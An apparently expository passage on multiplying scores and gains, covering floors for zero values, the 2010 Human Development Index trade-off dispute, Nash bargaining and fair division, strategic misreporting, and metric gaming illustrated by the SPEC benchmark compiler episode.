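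Measurement errors also matter more when a factor is small, because an error changes the product by the same percentage as it changes the factor. If inspectors can measure ethics only to within 0.03, A's product is uncertain by 5%, since 0.03 is 5% of 0.6. B's is uncertain by 60% and could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.072. The factor with the most influence on B's score is therefore also the one inspectors know least precisely relative to its size.

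### Exact zeros

When a factor is exactly zero, the product can't distinguish between options that differ enormously. Option C, with (0.9, 0.9, 0), ties with (0.1, 0.1, 0) and with (0, 0, 0). If many options have a zero, the bottom of the ranking is one large tie. (Zeros in people's welfare cause the same problem when the factors are the gains of different people.)

C can still raise its score by improving stability, since each point of stability adds 0.81 points to its product. An option at (0.9, 0, 0) scores zero until it improves both ethics and stability, even if it raises one of them to 1. A manager paid by the score has no reason to fix one problem first, and a computer program that searches by changing one factor at a time gets no information about which factor to change.

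The geometric mean has the same ties as the product, but it rises more steeply just above zero. If C's stability rose from 0 to 0.001, its product would be only 0.00081, but its geometric mean would be 0.093. People who report the geometric mean to avoid alarmingly small numbers may therefore exaggerate tiny differences from zero.

### Choosing a floor

The usual way to deal with zeros is to replace them with a small positive value, called a floor. C's product is then 0.81 times the floor. C beats B with a floor of 0.1, just as it did when a single partial mark raised its stability to 0.1, but loses with a floor of 0.01. The two tie at a floor of about 0.056. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of floor, even though C and B haven't changed, and neither 0.1 nor 0.01 is obviously wrong.

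How the designer applies the floor matters too.

| Rule | B | C | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros become 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.0081 | B |
| Zeros become 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.081 | C |
| Anything below 0.1 becomes 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.081 | B |
| Add 0.1 to every factor | 0.165 | 0.100 | B |

Each rule has a side effect. If only exact zeros become 0.1, C would halve its score by improving its stability from 0 to 0.05, because 0.05 is left unchanged. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, credits the economist Amartya Sen with noticing this "horrendous discontinuity" in UN indices that replace zeros. Raising everything below 0.1 to 0.1 removes the jump, but then B gets no credit for improving its ethics from 0.05 to 0.09. Adding 0.1 to every factor avoids both problems but changes the trade-off rates everywhere. For B, one point of ethics would be worth about 7 points of efficiency instead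 of 20.

Tying the floor to the precision of the measurement would make the score depend on how many visits were inspected. The case for such a floor is that a zero from 50 inspected visits only shows that the true rate is low. An inspector could, for instance, add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that no successes in 50 visits would count as 1/52, or 0.019. But no successes in 500 visits would count as 0.002, so inspecting ten times as many visits would cut C's score to about a tenth of what it was.

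Rescaling, which subtracts a lower bound and divides by the range, also sets a zero, even if the designer fixes both bounds in advance instead of taking them from the data. Alkire and Foster (2010), in *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (HDI)*, point out that with a geometric mean the upper bound doesn't affect the ranking, since it only changes the factor's unit. The lower bound does affect it. Suppose life expectancy is 50 years in one country and 70 in another, and the product of the first country's other factors is 1.75 times the second's. With a lower bound of 20 years, the countries are 30 and 50 years above it, and the first scores higher because 30 × 1.75 is 52.5. With a lower bound of 25, they are 25 and 45 years above it, and the second scores higher because 25 × 1.75 is only 43.75. The Human Development Index lowered this bound from 25 to 20 years in 2010.

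### The Human Development Index in 2010

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index, or HDI, since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For income, UNDP takes the logarithms of the actual value and of the minimum and maximum before rescaling, because an extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich.

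For its first twenty years the index was the arithmetic mean of the three factors. UNDP switched to the geometric mean in the 2010 report, mainly because the arithmetic mean made the factors perfect substitutes, and it wanted the index to reflect how well-rounded a country's performance was.

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Ravallion, the World Bank's research director, calculated the trade-off rates in the new HDI formula. The rate between life expectancy and income is the extra annual income per person that would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by one year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he put it at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The second figure is more than 17,000 times the first, although the richest country's income was only 460 times Zimbabwe's.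 If a policy in Zimbabwe raised annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year, the country's HDI would rise.

The figure for Zimbabwe is easy to check. Let L be life expectancy, Y income per person and Y₀ the lower bound for income. One more year of life raises the geometric mean by a proportion of 1/[3(L − 20)], and one more dollar raises it by 1/[3Y ln(Y/Y₀)]. Dividing the first by the second gives

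value of a year of life = Y ln(Y/Y₀) / (L − 20).

Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, and the lower bound for income was $163. The formula gives 176 × 0.0767 / 27, or $0.50, which matches Ravallion's figure apart from rounding. The key number is 0.0767, the logarithm of 176/163. It is small because UNDP had set the lower bound at the lowest income in its data, which was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, leaving the country with an income factor of about 0.01.

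The table separates the effects of the geometric mean, the logarithm and the lower bound. It compares Zimbabwe with an imaginary rich country that has an income of $80,000 and a life expectancy of 76. Every row except the last uses the 2010 bounds.

| Formula | Zimbabwe | Rich country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, income not logged | $1,710 | $1,710 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean, income logged | $18 | $8,200 | 455 |
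| Geometric mean, income not logged | $0.48 | $1,430 | 3,000 |
| Geometric mean, income logged (2010 HDI) | $0.50 | $8,900 | 17,700 |
| The same, with a lower bound of $100 | $3.70 | $9,500 | 2,600 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the logarithm already made the value of a year proportional to income. Switching to the geometric mean cut Zimbabwe's value from $18 to 50 cents. The logarithm had almost no effect on that drop, since the value would be 48 cents without it, but it raises the rich country's value about sixfold. Zimbabwe's value was so low because of the lower bound on income. If the bound had been $100 instead of $163, a year there would have been worth about seven times as much, though still very little.

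Ravallion agreed about the main cause. He found that the new bounds alone did not lower the value of life much, but the geometric mean did, for all but eight of the 169 countries. He added that different bounds would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new formula. Income was the factor near zero, so extra income raised a poor country's score a lot, while better health hardly raised it at all. The index also placed a very high value on an extra year of school, which Ravallion estimated at many times what that year adds to people's earnings.

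In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, he also compared Zimbabwe's HDI of 0.14 with the 0.24 of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To close the gap by raising one factor alone, Zimbabwe would have to multiply it by about (0.24/0.14)³, or five. For health, that would take a life expectancy of 154 years. For education, it would take 41 years of schooling instead of 8. But an income of $240 would be enough, a rise of 36% from $176, because on a logarithmic scale $240 is about five times as far above the lower bound as $176 is.

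### The dispute

The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi brought Ravallion's paper into public debate in December 2010 with *The First Law of Development Stats*, a post on their blog Aid Watch. They complained that the new index had a "weakest link", which in practice was very low income. The countries it marked down most were all in Africa: Zimbabwe, Liberia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Burundi, Madagascar, Malawi, Niger and Togo. Some had decent health and education figures given how poor they were, and Easterly and Freschi remarked that earlier Human Development Reports had celebrated such cases.

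Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UN office that produces the index, replied that it measures capabilities and was never meant to measure welfare. Capabilities, in Sen's work, are people's real opportunities to live in ways they value. Extra income expands them greatly when people lack food and shelter, but hardly at all once they are rich. In his view, the 17,000-to-1 ratio reflects how little an extra dollar does in a rich country and does not put a monetary value on anyone's life. He defended the geometric mean by arguing that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should care more about health than it did before. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

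In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw. But he thought it odd to defend a formula because it changed the trade-offs while claiming that the trade-offs were irrelevant. He also showed that the value of a dollar in rich countries only partly explained the trade-offs, because the weight on longevity itself had fallen. Under the old index, with bounds of 25 and 85 years, one more year of life added about 0.0056 to any country's HDI. Under the new one, by his figures, it added 0.0017 to Zimbabwe's.

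Ravallion's argument is stronger on this point, because Rodríguez's answer doesn't address that drop. His epidemic example doesn't help either, because Zimbabwe had the fourth-lowest life expectancy in the world. In a geometric mean, a fall in life expectancy does raise the value of a year of life, as he says, but a low income factor reduces it, and Zimbabwe's income factor was much closer to zero than its life expectancy factor.

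The 1.8 points are harder to judge, since both men may be right. Ravallion's chart showed large downward revisions for countries with a low HDI, most of them African. A regional average can easily hide these revisions. UNDP now calculates regional figures by applying the formula to the region's average income, schooling and life expectancy. If it did so in 2010, Zimbabwe's near-zero income would have had little effect on Africa's figure. Zimbabwe scored 0.14, whereas an arithmetic mean of the same three factors would have been about 0.33.

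Ravallion's preferred replacement was an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. It transforms each factor so that gains count for less as the factor rises, for instance by taking a square root, and then adds the results. An extra year of life adds more to the index where lives are short, but the amount no longer depends on income. In the worked example, averaging the square roots gives A 0.77, B 0.72 and C 0.63. This method also ranks A above B, and C keeps the credit for its other two factors despite scoring zero on stability.

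However, Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. He traced both faults to the assumptions, or axioms, behind each index and built a new index without them. Its trade-offs would come partly from asking the public what they should be, which resembles Keeney and Raiffa's method of deriving a formula from someone's choices. His findings also mean that a ranking that looks right, the test most people would apply to a new index, is not enough to show that the index's trade-off rates are acceptable.

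Anand, who had worked on the early Human Development Reports with Sen, later objected to the geometric mean on ethical grounds. He argued that an extra year of life should count equally wherever someone lives it, but the new formula gives it less weight in countries with less income or less schooling. UNDP had defended the geometric mean in its 2010 report by saying that changes in any dimension should not "go unnoticed", and Anand used the same argument against it. In his example, a country has factors of 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income. If health improves to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at zero.

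Anand recommended going back to the arithmetic mean. A year of life would then add the same amount to every country's HDI, as his test requires. The change would fail Ravallion's test, which values that year in dollars, because the logarithm of income would still make it worth hundreds of times more in the richest country than in the poorest. It would also once again let a high score in one dimension fully compensate for a low score in another, which is why UNDP changed the formula.

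In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), Ravallion complained that publishers of composite indices rarely state the trade-offs their formulas imply. For efficiency × ethics × stability, a small table could state the trade-off rates at a few typical options. If it included both B and E, it would show that a point of ethics is worth 20 points of efficiency at one option and about an eighteenth of a point at the other.

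### How the index works today

UNDP has kept the geometric mean. According to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the bounds are now 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for income, which still enters as a logarithm. The education factor is the arithmetic mean of a score for the schooling children can expect (0 to 18 years) and a score for the schooling adults have had (0 to 15 years). UNDP lets a high score on one fully offset a low score on the other because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school.

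In the notes' worked example, Benin has factors of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, just below the arithmetic mean of 0.525. The formula above values a year of life in Benin at about $340, or 9% of the country's income of $3,806. That share is close to the roughly 10% that Ravallion found for rich countries in 2010, when the figure for Zimbabwe was under 0.3%.

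The extreme valuations have gone because no country is close to the lower bound any more. Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) gives scores from the 2026 report ranging from 0.975 for Iceland to 0.410 for South Sudan. If the formula is the same as in 2025, cubing South Sudan's score gives the product of its factors, 0.069. No factor can exceed 1, so none of them can be lower than 0.069. Zimbabwe's income factor in 2010 was about a sixth of that. If income fell to $110 in a country with a life expectancy of 58, a year of life there would be worth 28 cents under the formula.

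In 2023, nine countries had incomes above $75,000, the level beyond which extra income adds nothing to the HDI. For these countries, no increase in income could make up for even the smallest loss of life expectancy.

### Zeros in the inequality-adjusted index

National averages are almost never zero, but individual people often have no schooling or no income. This matters for the inequality-adjusted HDI, which UNDP also introduced in 2010. It reduces each factor by a fraction that depends on how unequally the factor is distributed, A = 1 − g/μ, where g is the geometric mean across people and μ is the arithmetic mean. If everyone has the same amount, g equals μ and there is no reduction. But if a single person has zero, g is zero and A is 1, so the factor falls to zero and so does the whole index.

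UNDP avoids this by adding one year to everybody's schooling before calculating A. The choice of one year has a large effect. Suppose half the adults in a country have nine years of schooling and half have none.

| Added to everyone | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Reduction A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.16 | 5.5 | 43% |
| 0.1 years | 0.95 | 4.6 | 79% |
| 0.01 years | 0.30 | 4.51 | 93% |
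| Nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 100% |

Real reductions are about the same size as the one in the first row. In UNDP's example, Nepal, adults average 4.5 years of schooling and A for education is about 40%, which lowers the education factor from 0.534 to 0.320. A smaller addition would have lowered it further.

In 2010, UNDP treated incomes differently, replacing zero and negative values with the smallest value found in the bottom 0.5% of positive incomes and cutting off the top 0.5% of the distribution. The 2025 notes keep the extra year of schooling but give no replacement rule for incomes. In its 2010 gender inequality index, UNDP entered women's share of seats as 0.1% for countries with no women in parliament, explaining that women there did have some political influence. Anand asked why it was 0.1% and not 0.01% or 0.001%. He added that if influence outside parliament counts, UNDP should measure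 it for every country.

Alkire and Foster designed the inequality-adjusted index. In a passage that Anand quotes, they call the geometric mean's sensitivity to the lowest values a strength when the data are well defined, because it draws attention to the poorest people. They consider it a problem when the zero is not natural or the lowest values are unreliable, and they report that different replacements for zero changed the rankings. They suggest choosing the replacement on ethical grounds and testing how much the choice matters.

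Anand opposes any replacement of zeros. If someone has no income, he argues, then zero is the correct figure, and an index that can't handle it is the wrong one to use. One can either accept a score of zero or use another formula. He had followed this rule in his own research on how unevenly India's health workers are distributed. Some districts had no workers in certain categories, and one standard measure of inequality can't handle zeros, so he instead used others that can, including the Gini coefficient.

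## The Nash product: multiplying people's gains

Bargaining theorists also multiply, but they multiply people's gains. A gain of zero has a definite meaning, which is that the person is as well off as if the talks had failed. The case for multiplying is also stronger here than for an index, because the product follows from a few assumptions about what a reasonable agreement looks like.

### Nash's bargaining problem

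Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both benefit from cooperating but have to agree on how, such as an employer and a union negotiating over wages. Each person's utility is derived from choices between gambles, as in Keeney and Raiffa's method, so its zero and unit are both arbitrary. Nash set the zero at their fallback, the outcome if they don't cooperate. Only the unit is then arbitrary, so each person's gain is on a ratio scale. He also let the two settle by lottery, so if two deals are possible, so is a coin toss between them.

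He then looked for a rule that picks one deal from any set of possible deals and meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **No waste.** The rule never picks a deal if another deal would be better for both people.
- **Symmetry.** If the possible gains look the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
- **Independence.** If some of the deals that the rule didn't pick become unavailable, it still picks the same deal.
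- **Irrelevance of units.** Changing the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the deal.

The only rule that meets all four is to pick the deal with the highest product of the two gains. To prove this, we can choose units so that this deal gives each person a gain of 1. No possible deal then has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and the (1, 1) deal otherwise, would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. We can therefore add imaginary deals to make a larger, symmetrical set in which no deal's gains add up to more than 2. In that set, symmetry and no waste force the rule to pick (1, 1). By independence, the rule still picks (1, 1) when the imaginary deals are removed.

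Nash's example is a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given the utilities Nash assigns to the items, the product is highest when Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. The sum would rise to 18 if Bill gave only the book for the same three items, but Jack would then gain nothing. The sum also depends on the units, as it did for the pollution figures. If all of Jack's utilities were ten times as large, the sum would be highest if Bill gave away everything he owned and got at most the pen in return.

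Independence is the most debatable axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing €100, every euro is worth the same to them, and they get nothing if they can't agree. The product gives them €50 each. If a new law says Bob can't receive more than €50, independence requires the same split, even though Bob's maximum has halved and Ann's is still €100. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Under the new law, Ann would get about €66.70 and Bob about €33.30. Choosing the product therefore means accepting an axiom that reasonable people may reject.

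### From two people to many

For larger groups, the product of everyone's utilities is called Nash social welfare. The 2025 survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* credits the definition to Nash and to a 1979 paper by Kaneko and Nakamura. One of its main uses is dividing things that can't be cut up, such as the furniture in an inheritance. There, the natural zero point for each person's utility is getting nothing.

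An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. This is impossible if two heirs both want the only ring, so economists use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that if Ann envies Bob, removing some single item from his share would end her envy. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that every allocation with the highest product meets this standard. They also showed that no other allocation could make someone better off than under such an allocation without making someone else worse off. The proof assumes that each person values a share at the sum of what its items are worth to them.

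Maximizing the product limits envy. Suppose Ann would still envy Bob whichever one of his items we ignored. Take the item of Bob's that is worth least to him relative to what it is worth to her. Caragiannis and colleagues show that moving it to Ann would raise her utility by a large enough proportion to outweigh Bob's loss. The product would rise, so the original allocation can't have had the highest product.

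Maximising the sum of utilities, or the smallest utility, doesn't guarantee envy-freeness up to one good. Letting people take turns to choose does, but it can miss swaps that would benefit everyone. Suksompong (2022) showed in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* that, among rules that apply a function to each person's utility and maximise the total, only the one using the logarithm, which is equivalent to maximising the product, always meets this standard. According to *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026), the product remains the only such rule even if the standard is loosened to allow removing any fixed number of goods to end the envy. This is a much better argument for multiplying than the usual one, that a product penalises low values, because many other formulas do that too.

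Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, has used the product since May 2016. Each user spreads 1,000 points over the items. That January, one of four brothers dividing an inheritance had written to the site about a test in which three people each valued five items equally. The site had given three items to one person and one to each of the others. Counting each item as one point, that allocation has a product of 3 (3 × 1 × 1), while a split of two, two and one has a product of 4. Caragiannis and colleagues later tested the product on 1,281 real cases from the site. In more than 95% of them, everyone got at least their maximin share, which is what a person could secure by sorting the items into as many shares as there were people and keeping the worst one. Nobody in any of the cases got less than three quarters of that share.

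The guarantee is weaker when items affect each other's value, as a left and right shoe do. In some such cases, no allocation is both free of waste and envy-free up to one good.

### When someone must get nothing

If three people are dividing two items, somebody gets nothing, so every allocation has a product of zero. Caragiannis and colleagues deal with this by finding the largest group of people who can all get something and then maximising the product within that group. Everyone else gets nothing. If several groups are equally large, any of them may be used, so the rule doesn't determine which of the three people is left out. Unlike a floor, this method needs no made-up number, and it keeps both guarantees.

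The problem is worse when governments use such formulas to compare policies, because people's well-being can fall below zero. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, favour giving extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The standard formulas for this, the Atkinson family, apply a function to each person's well-being and add up the results. One member uses the logarithm, so it ranks policies by the product of everyone's well-being. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so this formula has a zero bounding problem, meaning that it works only if everyone's well-being is above zero under every policy.

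The zero also has to be chosen. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, measures lifetime well-being on an interval scale and turns it into a ratio scale by choosing a "zero" life and subtracting its value from all the others. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that no choice works. If zero is a life just barely not worth living, then a life of constant suffering falls below it, and one such life leaves the total undefined. If zero is the worst possible life, there may be no such life, since any terrible life could contain more suffering.

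A third possibility is to set zero at the worst level that anyone would reach under the available policies. But then adding a policy that nobody wants can change the decision. Nebel shows this with an example that uses square roots, and the product gives the same result. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a government can either raise the well-being of both by 1 or raise Bob's alone by 3. Zero is their present level, so the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 3 = 0, and the government should help both. Adding a policy that would make each of them worse off by 100 lowers zero by 100. The products become 101 × 101 = 10,201 and 100 × 103 = 10,300, so the government should help only Bob.

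Bargaining doesn't have this problem, because anyone who would end up below their fallback can refuse the deal. Governments don't need everyone's consent.

### Geometric rationality

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of LessWrong posts, defends multiplication more broadly. The usual expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The geometric expectation raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. An even chance of 1 or 4 has an expected value of 2.5 but a geometric expectation of 2.

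Garrabrant applies this to people who don't know which member of the group they will be. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later explanation of the series, quotes his claim that Nash bargaining amounts to "geometrically maximizing expected utility with respect to your uncertainty about your identity". If you are equally likely to be anyone in the group, your geometric expectation is the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, so you would choose the option with the highest product.

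This makes the product easier to understand, but it mostly shifts the disagreement to how to treat uncertainty about identity. Someone who used the ordinary expected value would maximise average utility, and therefore the sum. Someone who prefers the product must already believe that uncertainty about identity calls for multiplying, while the utilities themselves still come from ordinary expected values.

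Maximising the product can also require a lottery. If Ann and Bob both want the only ring and each values it at 1, giving it to either one makes the product zero, but tossing a coin gives each an expected gain of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* acknowledges that Nash bargaining often leads to randomising, while in standard utility theory nobody can strictly prefer a lottery to all of its outcomes. For two people and one ring, the coin toss seems right, and the conflict with utility theory may only show that a group shouldn't choose as if it were one person.

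### How much people gain

A more serious objection is that the product ignores how much one person gains compared with another. Suppose Ann is in severe pain, Bob has a mild headache, and they have 100 millilitres of a painkiller to share, which relieves each person's pain in proportion to the dose. Maximizing the product gives them 50 millilitres each, even if every millilitre relieves a hundred times as much pain in Ann as in Bob. Like a change of units, the factor of a hundred scales the product equally for every possible split, so it doesn't affect which split has the highest product.

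The product takes account of how strongly Ann prefers one thing to another. It leaves out only how the strength of her preferences compares with Bob's. There is no accepted way to measure that, and a sum that relied on people's own reports would reward whoever exaggerated most. These are good reasons to leave the comparison out when heirs with equal claims are dividing furniture, but poor ones when a nurse can see who is in agony.

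### Lying to raise one's share

Because units are irrelevant, Ann gains nothing by claiming that everything matters ten times as much to her. She and Bob can still lie in other ways.

Suppose they are dividing €100 again, and each gets nothing if they don't agree. Ann's utility is linear: it equals the number of euros she gets. Bob's is the square root of his euros, so he is more averse to risk. If Ann gets x, the product is x√(100 − x), which is highest when she gets €66.70 and Bob gets €33.30. But if Bob claims that his utility is linear too, the rule gives him €50. Many people would find this equal split fairer, but it is worse by the rule's own standard, because the product of their real utilities falls from 385 to 354.

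Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this kind of lie in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. When two people divide a single good and can't claim that extra units are worth more than earlier ones, each does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other claims. The result is always an equal split, whatever their true preferences. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) extended the analysis to several goods and other bargaining rules, so the weakness isn't limited to the Nash product.

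Lying about the fallback works too. If both have linear utility but Ann claims she would have €20 without a deal, the rule maximises (x − 20)(100 − x) and gives her €60 instead of €50. Every extra euro she claims brings her another 50 cents. Bob can restore the equal split by claiming €20 as well, but if they keep raising their claims until they total more than €100, no deal can satisfy both and they get nothing. Ann could also improve her real fallback, for example by spending time getting a rival offer she doesn't want.

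Points for indivisible goods are just as easy to manipulate. Say Ann gives a piano 900 points and a desk 100, while Bob honestly values them at 600 and 400.

| Bob's report (piano, desk) | Ann gets piano, Bob gets desk | Bob gets piano, Ann gets desk | Bob's real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 600, 400 | 900 × 400 = 360,000 | 600 × 100 = 60,000 | 400 |
| False: 950, 50 | 900 × 50 = 45,000 | 950 × 100 = 95,000 | 600 |

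By lying, Bob gets the piano, and the product of their real values falls to a sixth of what it was. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that with points like these, no rule can be truthful, fair and efficient at once. They found an exception when people either want an item or don't, and value all the items they want equally. Choosing the division with the highest product, and breaking ties in a fixed way, then gives no person or group a reason to lie.

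### Efficiency, ethics and stability are not people

Only part of the justification for the Nash product carries over to efficiency × ethics × stability. The no-waste axiom is plausible enough for most options, and any fixed formula satisfies independence when the number it gives each option doesn't depend on the other options. The problems are with symmetry, the utilities and the fallback.

Nash justified symmetry by assuming that both people are equally skilled at bargaining. Between heirs, symmetry is fair because they have equal claims. Neither reason applies to efficiency and ethics, and a designer who multiplies because ethics is special has already rejected treating the factors equally. The two-step rule for zeros would rank an abusive provider at (0.9, 0, 0.9) level with option C, an unreliable one at (0.9, 0.9, 0), since each has two positive factors with a product of 0.81. A city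 has little reason to treat these two providers as equals.

The scores also aren't utilities. Ann's utility records which gambles she would accept, while an ethics score of 0.6 usually records how many boxes an inspector ticked, so there is no reason to treat a coin toss between two ethics scores as equal to their average. A provider that is fast and cruel on half its days scores (1, 0) for efficiency and ethics on those days, and if it is slow and kind on the others, it scores (0, 1). The product is zero every day, but the average scores are 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is 0.25. In bargaining, that 0.25 represents a fair chance at the ring, which Ann and Bob both want, but here it rewards the provider for alternating between cruelty and slowness.

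In wage talks, the fallback is a fact about the world, such as a strike or a job elsewhere. For an ethics score, somebody has to choose the fallback, and that choice can change the ranking, just as the choice of lower bounds can in the Human Development Index. Raising the fallback from 0 to 0.1 on every factor would move option A, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), ahead of D, at (1.0, 0.22, 1.0).

Whoever chooses the fallback can also change the result, as Ann could when she claimed hers. Suppose a provider has 100 staff hours to divide between working faster and treating patients better, and each factor rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. The product is highest at 50 hours each. If an auditor decides that the conduct achieved with 20 hours is only the legal minimum and should count as zero, the product is highest with 60 hours spent on treating patients better. The auditor may be right, but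 nothing in bargaining theory supports that decision.

One reply is that bargainers don't have to be separate people. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* discusses an example of Garrabrant's in which one part of a person wants to improve the world and another wants to play video games. The two parts bargain over how the person spends their time in each world they might have been born into. Suppose there are five equally likely worlds, in which an hour of work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good, and the altruistic part has twice the bargaining power. The weighted product is highest if the person works all the time in the three worlds where work does the most good and plays all the time in the other two. The comparison with bargaining makes sense because both parts have something they want and something to lose. An organisation could imitate this by giving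 each factor its own manager with a veto, but the ethics manager's veto would then protect patients more reliably than the multiplication.

Another way to keep Nash's justification is to multiply the gains of the people involved, such as patients, care workers and taxpayers, each measured from what they would have without the service. Ethics would then no longer be a separate factor, because mistreating patients would lower their gains. But this protects only the people whose gains are included. If a city and a care company multiply only their two gains, the deal with the highest product could still be terrible for the patients.

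## How an optimiser raises the product without doing better

A formula that leaves patients out can harm them without anyone intending it. Adding an ethics factor gives a provider that depends on the score a reason to raise its ethics figure, but not necessarily to treat anyone better. A tenfold rise in any factor raises the product tenfold, whether the rise comes from a real improvement, a false report or a new definition.

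### Faking the smallest factor

Option B, at (1.0, 0.05, 0.9), has a product of 0.045. If the optimiser falsely reports B's ethics as 0.5 instead of 0.05, B's score rises to 0.45, more than twice A's 0.216. Reporting 0.24 would be enough to match A.

If factors can't exceed 1, faking a factor can multiply the score by at most one over that factor's true value. For ethics, that limit is 20 for B and 1.67 for A, so the providers who treat people worst have the most to gain from lying about it. With an equal-weight average, B could multiply its score by only 1.5 and A by 1.2. A sudden jump from 0.05 to 0.5 might attract an inspector's attention, but B could also reach 0.5 in ten years by raising its reported ethics score 26% a year. In the first year, that score would rise from 0.05 to 0.063, a smaller change than most inspectors could detect.

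A common defence against gaming is to use more measures. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including integrity and quality of work. But when scores are multiplied, a provider with one very low factor can gain a lot by gaming that factor alone. Suppose it scores 0.8 on six factors and 0.05 on the seventh, which it reports as 0.5. Its geometric mean rises by 39% and its arithmetic mean by 9%. If all seven factors were equal, falsely doubling one would raise the geometric mean by 10% and the arithmetic mean by 14%. Compared with averaging, multiplying therefore rewards gaming more when one factor is very low and slightly less when the factors are equal.

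### Inflating a factor that has no ceiling

If efficiency has no ceiling, B can overtake A by raising its efficiency above 4.8, as noted earlier. Even if B's ethics score were a tenth as high, an efficiency above 48 would be enough. When efficiency means output per unit of cost, B could achieve part of this increase by leaving costs out of its accounts. For example, if patients' relatives do half the work unpaid, B's recorded costs might halve and its efficiency double.

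The best-documented case of gaming a geometric mean involves factors of this kind. In 1989, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, released ten programs for comparing the speed of computers. For each program, a computer's ratio was the time an old machine, the VAX-11/780, took to run it divided by the time the computer took. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 magazine article by Case, explains that the overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios.

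One of the programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices (tables of numbers) and spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and several companies bought or developed compilers that made this line run much faster. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, compares an IBM workstation's results under an ordinary compiler and an enhanced one. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 run more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. The ratio for matrix300 reached 729.8, while the other programs' ratios ranged from just over 30 to just over 140.

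Making one program in ten run nine times as fast raises the geometric mean by about 25%, because the tenth root of 9 is about 1.25. To match that without the trick, a rival would have to run all ten programs about 25% faster. The arithmetic mean would be inflated even more. If the other nine ratios averaged 70 and the ratio for matrix300 went from 80 to 730, it would rise from 71 to 136. The geometric mean protects better than the arithmetic mean against inflating a factor that is already high, but worse against inflating a very low one.

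The speedup on matrix300 was real. Case calls the technique legitimate and says it helps many real programs, but matrix300 had so much weight in the score that the score exaggerated the benefit. SPEC dropped the program in 1992, partly for this reason. Matrix300 also finished in under six seconds on some machines, and because its input was written into the program, a compiler could do most of the work in advance.

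SPEC also increased the number of programs in its floating-point suite, which tests calculations with fractions, from six to fourteen. With more programs, a ninefold speed-up in one of them raised the overall score by 17% instead of 44%. One IBM workstation scored 40% lower on the new suite than on the old one, though other changes to the programs may explain part of the drop. According to Case, computer makers kept quoting the old scores because they were usually higher.

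### Compilers find the next test

The next target was eqntott, a program that spent about four fifths of its time in one small subroutine. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, describes how some compilers fetched several of its 16-bit numbers from memory at once. SPEC's rules prohibited software designed for a specific benchmark, but Weicker, vice chairman of the SPEC committee responsible, admitted that an unusually high ratio didn't prove that anyone had broken them. He suggested writing a program almost the same as the benchmark and checking whether the compiler translated it correctly and sped it up too.

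SPEC left eqntott out of its 1995 suite and concluded that benchmarks should change from time to time. It had already introduced rules for reporting a baseline result, which it describes as an attempt to stop vendors "from applying all sorts of esoteric compiler technology".

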